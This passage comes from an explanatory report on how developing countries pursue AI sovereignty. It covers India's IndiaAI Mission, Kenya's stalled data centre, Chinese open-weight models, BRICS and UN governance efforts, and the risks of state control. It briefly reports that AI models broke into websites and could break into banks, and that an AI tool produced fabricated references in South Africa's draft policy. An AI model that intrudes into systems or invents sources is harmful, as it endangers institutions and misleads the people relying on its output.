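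The International Health Regulations are an example of states authorising protection in advance. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025) explains that the regulations legally bind 196 states and require each of them to develop defences against health threats. Malawi has the same vote as Germany in the assembly that adopts the regulations, and a state can reject an amendment, as the United States did in 2025. Their main weakness has been a lack of money. The Congolese review took place 15 years after the rules came into force, so a legal duty had not been enough. Wang and colleagues note that the 2024 amendments provide for a mechanism to help developing countries find funds. An AI agreement on this model would need funding from the start.

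Consent is harder to establish when the government itself is the danger. One option is for states to consent in advance, as African states did in the African Union's founding treaty of 2000, which lets the union intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. But advance consent does not ensure that anyone will act. When the union's security council proposed sending 5,000 troops to Burundi in December 2015, Burundi refused and the other heads of state backed down.

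The Gambia is a better example because regional troops intervened with a narrow aim, at the request of a man who had just won an election. In December 2016 voters elected Adama Barrow, but the defeated president, Yahya Jammeh, refused to leave. West African troops entered the country in January 2017, and Jammeh went into exile two days later.

States could apply the same idea to AI. A regional treaty, approved by national parliaments, could require developers to suspend a government's access to their most powerful models after a coup or a cancelled election. A regional court could review the suspension, and hospitals and schools could keep their access. Such a treaty would give citizens more say than a promise between Anthropic and Washington does. It would not bind every government that needs restraining, because governments can leave regional blocs, as Mali's military rulers left the West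 African bloc in January 2025.

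## How developing countries have responded

Few agreements yet give developing countries a say over AI rules. In the meantime, many governments have tried to depend less on foreign suppliers, usually under the name of "sovereign AI". India funds its own models, and Malaysia has built on a Chinese one. Countries with less money have mostly looked to regional groups and the United Nations.

### India's national programme

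India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment*. The government selects private companies to supply most of the mission's chips instead of buying them itself, and it subsidises the researchers and start-ups that rent them. By June 2026 the shared pool had more than 45,000 chips.

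Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* reports that the technology ministry unveiled three new Indian models in November. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and its developer trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). It handles more than 100 languages and can run offline, where no foreign company could switch it off.

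EKA-1 is small compared with the leading developers' models. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter per token. If EKA-1 uses all its parameters on every token, its training took about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 1,000 H100s could perform in five weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.6 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. The investor Hemant Mohapatra estimated that a very large model would cost at least 300 times as much. EKA-1 could therefore help a government office that must keep its files offline, but it could not have replaced Fable 5 in June. Its training would still slightly exceed the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

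India still depends on foreign hardware. The chips in the shared pool come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). All five are American, so buying from several of them gives India little protection against US restrictions. The developer of the other two new models trained them on Google's cloud. India has approved 12 semiconductor projects, but the first factories will make much older kinds of chip.

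The June order made this dependence a more urgent problem. The journalist Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled infrastructure, to soften the effect of any future cut-off.

India may need good data in its own languages more than it needs more chips. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August. Running day and night, 45,000 chips would supply that in less than nine days. The figure may omit the hours set aside for national models, and some of the chips may not be in service yet. But Business Standard also reports that the suppliers are likely to offer capacity to companies abroad, which suggests that Indian researchers are not using all of it. Less than 2 per cent of the mission's budget goes to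 datasets, though foreign developers have little reason to produce good data in Indian languages.

### African strategies and a stalled data centre

Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity, and the continent's five largest markets together had less capacity than France in 2024, according to an article on the website iAfrica. The article also reports that Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have issued draft AI strategies since January 2025. All three describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty.

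A draft that South Africa published in April 2026 called for reducing "hardware dependence on the US and China", TechCentral reports. The communications minister withdrew the draft within weeks because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. Staff had used an AI tool to help write it and had not checked its output.

Locally owned projects often rely on the same suppliers. In March 2026 Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, opened what it calls Africa's first AI factory, a data centre for AI work in South Africa. It runs on chips from Nvidia, which is also a Cassava shareholder, according to the South African Institute of International Affairs article *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*

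Kenya's largest data centre project shows how much even a foreign-owned site can cost the host country. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre. It was due to open by May 2026, but construction had not begun by September 2025.

Ruto blames a shortage of electricity. He has said the data centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). That figure applies only to the long-term plan for one gigawatt. The first phase would need around 100 megawatts, or 3 per cent, based on figures in NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment*. Ruto was also using the example to defend a $38 billion infrastructure programme in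 the year before an election.

Money explains the delay better. *Setback for Microsoft's Africa cloud ambitions* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports that Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity every year, and that talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as they asked. Officials told Semafor that Kenya's treasury had withheld its approval. A senior official at the information ministry insisted in May that the project had not failed, but in September *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

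None of these accounts cites American export controls as an obstacle. The price of the machines and the electricity to run them were bigger obstacles for Kenya than any safety rule. The treasury may also have saved taxpayers from years of paying for capacity the government did not need.

African governments have more bargaining power over data than over chips. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia recently rejected health agreements linked to the United States that would have moved citizens' records abroad. Many governments now prefer to store data at home and process it abroad. This keeps the records under local law, but services that depend on the processing stop if the foreign processor withdraws.

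### Open-weight and Chinese models

A government that cannot afford to train its own model can download an open-weight one, which nobody abroad can then withdraw. According to SAIIA, this is why Malaysia used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for its national AI programme.

Chinese models are now the most downloaded of this type. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 818 million downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, against 601 million of American ones. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models made up 17.1 per cent of all downloads and American models 15.8 per cent. Downloads do not measure how many people use the models, since one programmer may download several versions and a ministry may serve a million people from a single copy. Chinese developers also release more models. The paper adds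 that about 70 per cent of model use still involves proprietary systems.

Small models are the cheapest option. ICTworks, a website on technology in development, argues that a model with 3 billion parameters can outperform a general model with 70 billion on a narrow task, such as screening patients for tuberculosis. It also argues that a university can adapt a small model on its own computers. Masakhane, a volunteer research network, has produced benchmarks for 52 African languages without a national supercomputer.

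ICTworks also suggests running such models on health workers' phones, but by its own figures this would be difficult. Only 24 per cent of Africans owned a smartphone in 2024, and a typical entry-level phone cost $39, about a quarter of average monthly income in sub-Saharan Africa. Even compressed, a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, and phones at that price rarely have that much free. A shared server in a district hospital would be more realistic.

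Downloading a Chinese model replaces some of the dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. Users need new versions as the technology improves, and SAIIA reports that Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems. Running the model also requires chips, which are usually American. Huawei sells its own chips, but using them may break American export rules.

Chinese models can also carry political restrictions abroad. Chinese law requires developers to register generative AI systems and filter their output. A Malaysian ministry can retrain a downloaded model to remove some of this bias, but it has to find the bias first. Taiwan's government funded its own model partly as an alternative to models designed to follow China's official values.

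Besides offering AI models, China supports digital projects abroad through its Digital Silk Road programme. Under the programme, it has signed agreements with around 40 countries and funded cables, mobile networks, data centres and surveillance systems. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil and South Africa, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed and which is based in Shanghai. Members may gain training and a say in Chinese-led standards, but the organisation has no authority over American exports.

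A country that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it if relations with Beijing worsen, so it is less dependent than a country that uses an American model over the internet. But a data centre that a Chinese company finances, equips and maintains creates much the same dependence as one that Microsoft runs.

### Bargaining as a group

Smaller states could get better terms by negotiating together. *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* (Anthony, 2025) argues that neighbouring countries could share infrastructure, agree common rules on data, and demand fairer contracts from foreign companies. So far, these countries have mainly issued declarations.

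The African Union (AU) adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It recommends that members develop skills, data and shared infrastructure, but it is not a treaty, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. The AU can make binding rules, but slowly. Its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, did not come into force until 2023, and it binds only the states that have ratified it.

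At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African leaders announced a $60 billion AI fund, though the announcement did not guarantee that anyone would pay into it. Among other things, the fund would pay for 12,000 Nvidia chips in five countries, about a quarter of the number in India's pool. In November 2025, Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development, set up an Africa AI Council to combine resources.

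Two texts from 2026 are called the New Delhi Declaration. More than 80 countries endorsed the first at India's AI Impact Summit in February. Its aims include wider access to computing power, but it does not oblige any country to sell or share chips.

The leaders of BRICS, a group of 11 large emerging economies, adopted the other on 12 September. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes their aim of a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". Their firmest promise on AI was to implement an earlier BRICS statement on how the world should govern it. They only "note the proposal" for a shared collection of public digital systems. According to Abrar's *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* (2026), an innovation fund for start-ups is still only an idea. No court or inspector can enforce these political commitments.

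BRICS members also want different things. China sells AI and wants others to adopt its models, while Ethiopia mostly buys. India chaired the September summit but had joined the American-led Pax Silica group in February. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, concludes that developing countries are unlikely to form a third bloc beside the United States and China in the near term. Cai and Guan expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as the price of computing power or data in local languages.

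Competition for investment divides African governments too. Hilda Barasa, a policy adviser in Kenya, told the news site Rest of World that no single African country has enough work for its own large AI data centre, according to iAfrica. Sharing one would make sense, but governments would have to trust each other enough to put it in another country, and a foreign company can offer one of them a better deal to host one alone.

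Some countries have something that AI companies need. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, lists scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable data and large markets. It warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because buyers then look for other suppliers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest producer of cobalt, suspended exports in 2025 and then imposed quotas to raise the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries and Chinese companies refine most of it, so the country would struggle to trade it for American chips.

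### A voice at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every government is represented, created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that "every country will have a seat at the table", according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*.

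The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Developing countries make up most of the assembly, so they had real influence over who joined. But the panel can only assess evidence. Its reports may inform policy without prescribing it, and it cannot compel Anthropic or DeepSeek to hand over a model for testing.

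The first Global Dialogue took place in July. Guterres said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in an international discussion of AI. He did not break them down by income, but most must be developing countries, because the richer ones had attended earlier summits. The 111 countries could speak and propose ideas, such as shared computing centres, but the meeting had no power to make binding rules.

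Governments are also paying more attention to the dangers. The Stanford memo reported that people in many poorer countries saw large-scale risks from AI as remote and worried more about dependence and jobs. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gives a different impression in an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. In September 2026, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly, up from about 50 the year before. Gill links the concern to incidents in which AI models broke into websites.

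On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). It would include common approaches to testing, independent checks on advanced models, and help for countries that cannot carry out the measures alone. Gill's figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* show the need for this help, since low-income countries have six teams that can respond to incidents, compared with about 500 in high-income countries.

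The call is not binding. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund to help countries develop their AI skills, but the closing statement names no donors. According to Stanford University figures that Cai and Guan cite, US private investors put that much into AI every four days in 2025. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to pay.

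Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most specific demand. She wants AI sellers to accept, as a condition of purchase, that the buyer's government can shut the system off. She also thinks an AI developer should pay if its system breaks into a Barbadian bank. Barbados is a high-income country, but it is small and buys its AI from abroad, as poorer states do.

An off-switch of this kind would help a government stop a dangerous system at home, but it would not keep a useful one running if the United States ordered the developer to withdraw it. To keep it running, a contract would need to provide a notice period or a spare copy of the model, and American law could still override both. A country with under 300,000 people has little chance of imposing such terms alone, but it might succeed if the whole Caribbean asked for them.

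### How much independence is possible

Tanner and colleagues argue that almost no country can control all of its own AI, from minerals and chips to data and models. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies where it depends on others and reduces the worst risks by forming partnerships, keeping a choice of suppliers, and using systems that it can move between suppliers.

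They suggest asking four things about each part of the system: whether its loss would stop everything else, whether the government could improve its position within three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and whether contracts or technical design could limit the damage. Ghana's health ministry, for example, can do almost nothing about who makes advanced chips. But it could write its software to work with several models, keep a downloaded one ready for emergencies, and require suppliers to return its data when a contract ends. These steps would cost far less than a national model and would have protected the ministry from an order like the one in June.

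SAIIA is less satisfied with this approach. It defines sovereignty as the ability to choose one's dependencies, and argues that countries which own little of the infrastructure have only "rented" their sovereignty. It believes developing countries should pool their money to own more of the machines. The Stanford memo adds that many governments do not trust American promises of access, and questions what a state with no valuable minerals, energy or data could offer in exchange for a firmer promise.

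Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all fund Brookings, one of the two institutes behind Tanner and colleagues' report, and all of them gain if countries keep buying from abroad. The report discloses this funding and says it did not influence the findings. Its main point is sound regardless, because a country that built its own data centre would still need foreign chips. But "interdependence" overstates how much others depend on Malawi. The United States and the Netherlands can each harm the other's chip industry, which gives both a reason to be careful, whereas American companies would lose very little if Malawi stopped buying from them.

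### Control by citizens

A government that gains control over AI may use that control against its own people. China is the best-documented example. It set out its policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, and restricted websites and service providers to exclude foreign companies and greatly extend state control over what people could read and say. Its rules for generative AI continue this policy. Although China depends less on American technology than any developing country does, its citizens cannot vote out the officials who decide what chatbots may tell them.

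Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, explains why other countries might follow. If leaders treat AI as a matter of national security, they can justify restricting all development to approved institutions. The high cost also favours large organisations with links to the state and the armed forces. Spending on defence and surveillance then crowds out medicine and education. Critics see the same process of securitisation in American export controls, but here the developing country's own government declares the emergency. Frazier's argument is a prediction and mainly concerns major powers. India's programme has not gone this way so far, since it supports hundreds of civilian projects and shares datasets publicly.

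Supporters of national control can reply that people can challenge their own government in ways they cannot challenge a foreign agency or company. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the national system of biometric identity numbers but stopped private companies from demanding them from customers. Kenya's High Court ruled in 2021 that the government had introduced a digital identity card unlawfully, because it had not first assessed the risks to people's data. South Africa's minister withdrew the draft AI policy because the government had published it and readers could check its references.

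These protections are slow and incomplete. India's parliament, for example, changed the law in 2019 to let banks and phone companies use the identity numbers again if customers agreed. The protections also exist only where courts and elections have some independence. Mali's Lakana 360 surveillance system ran on local machines and open models, which made it more "sovereign" than most African AI projects. But Mali had no legal political parties left to object to it, and the only organisation known to have acted against the system was Anthropic, which was not accountable to anyone in Mali.
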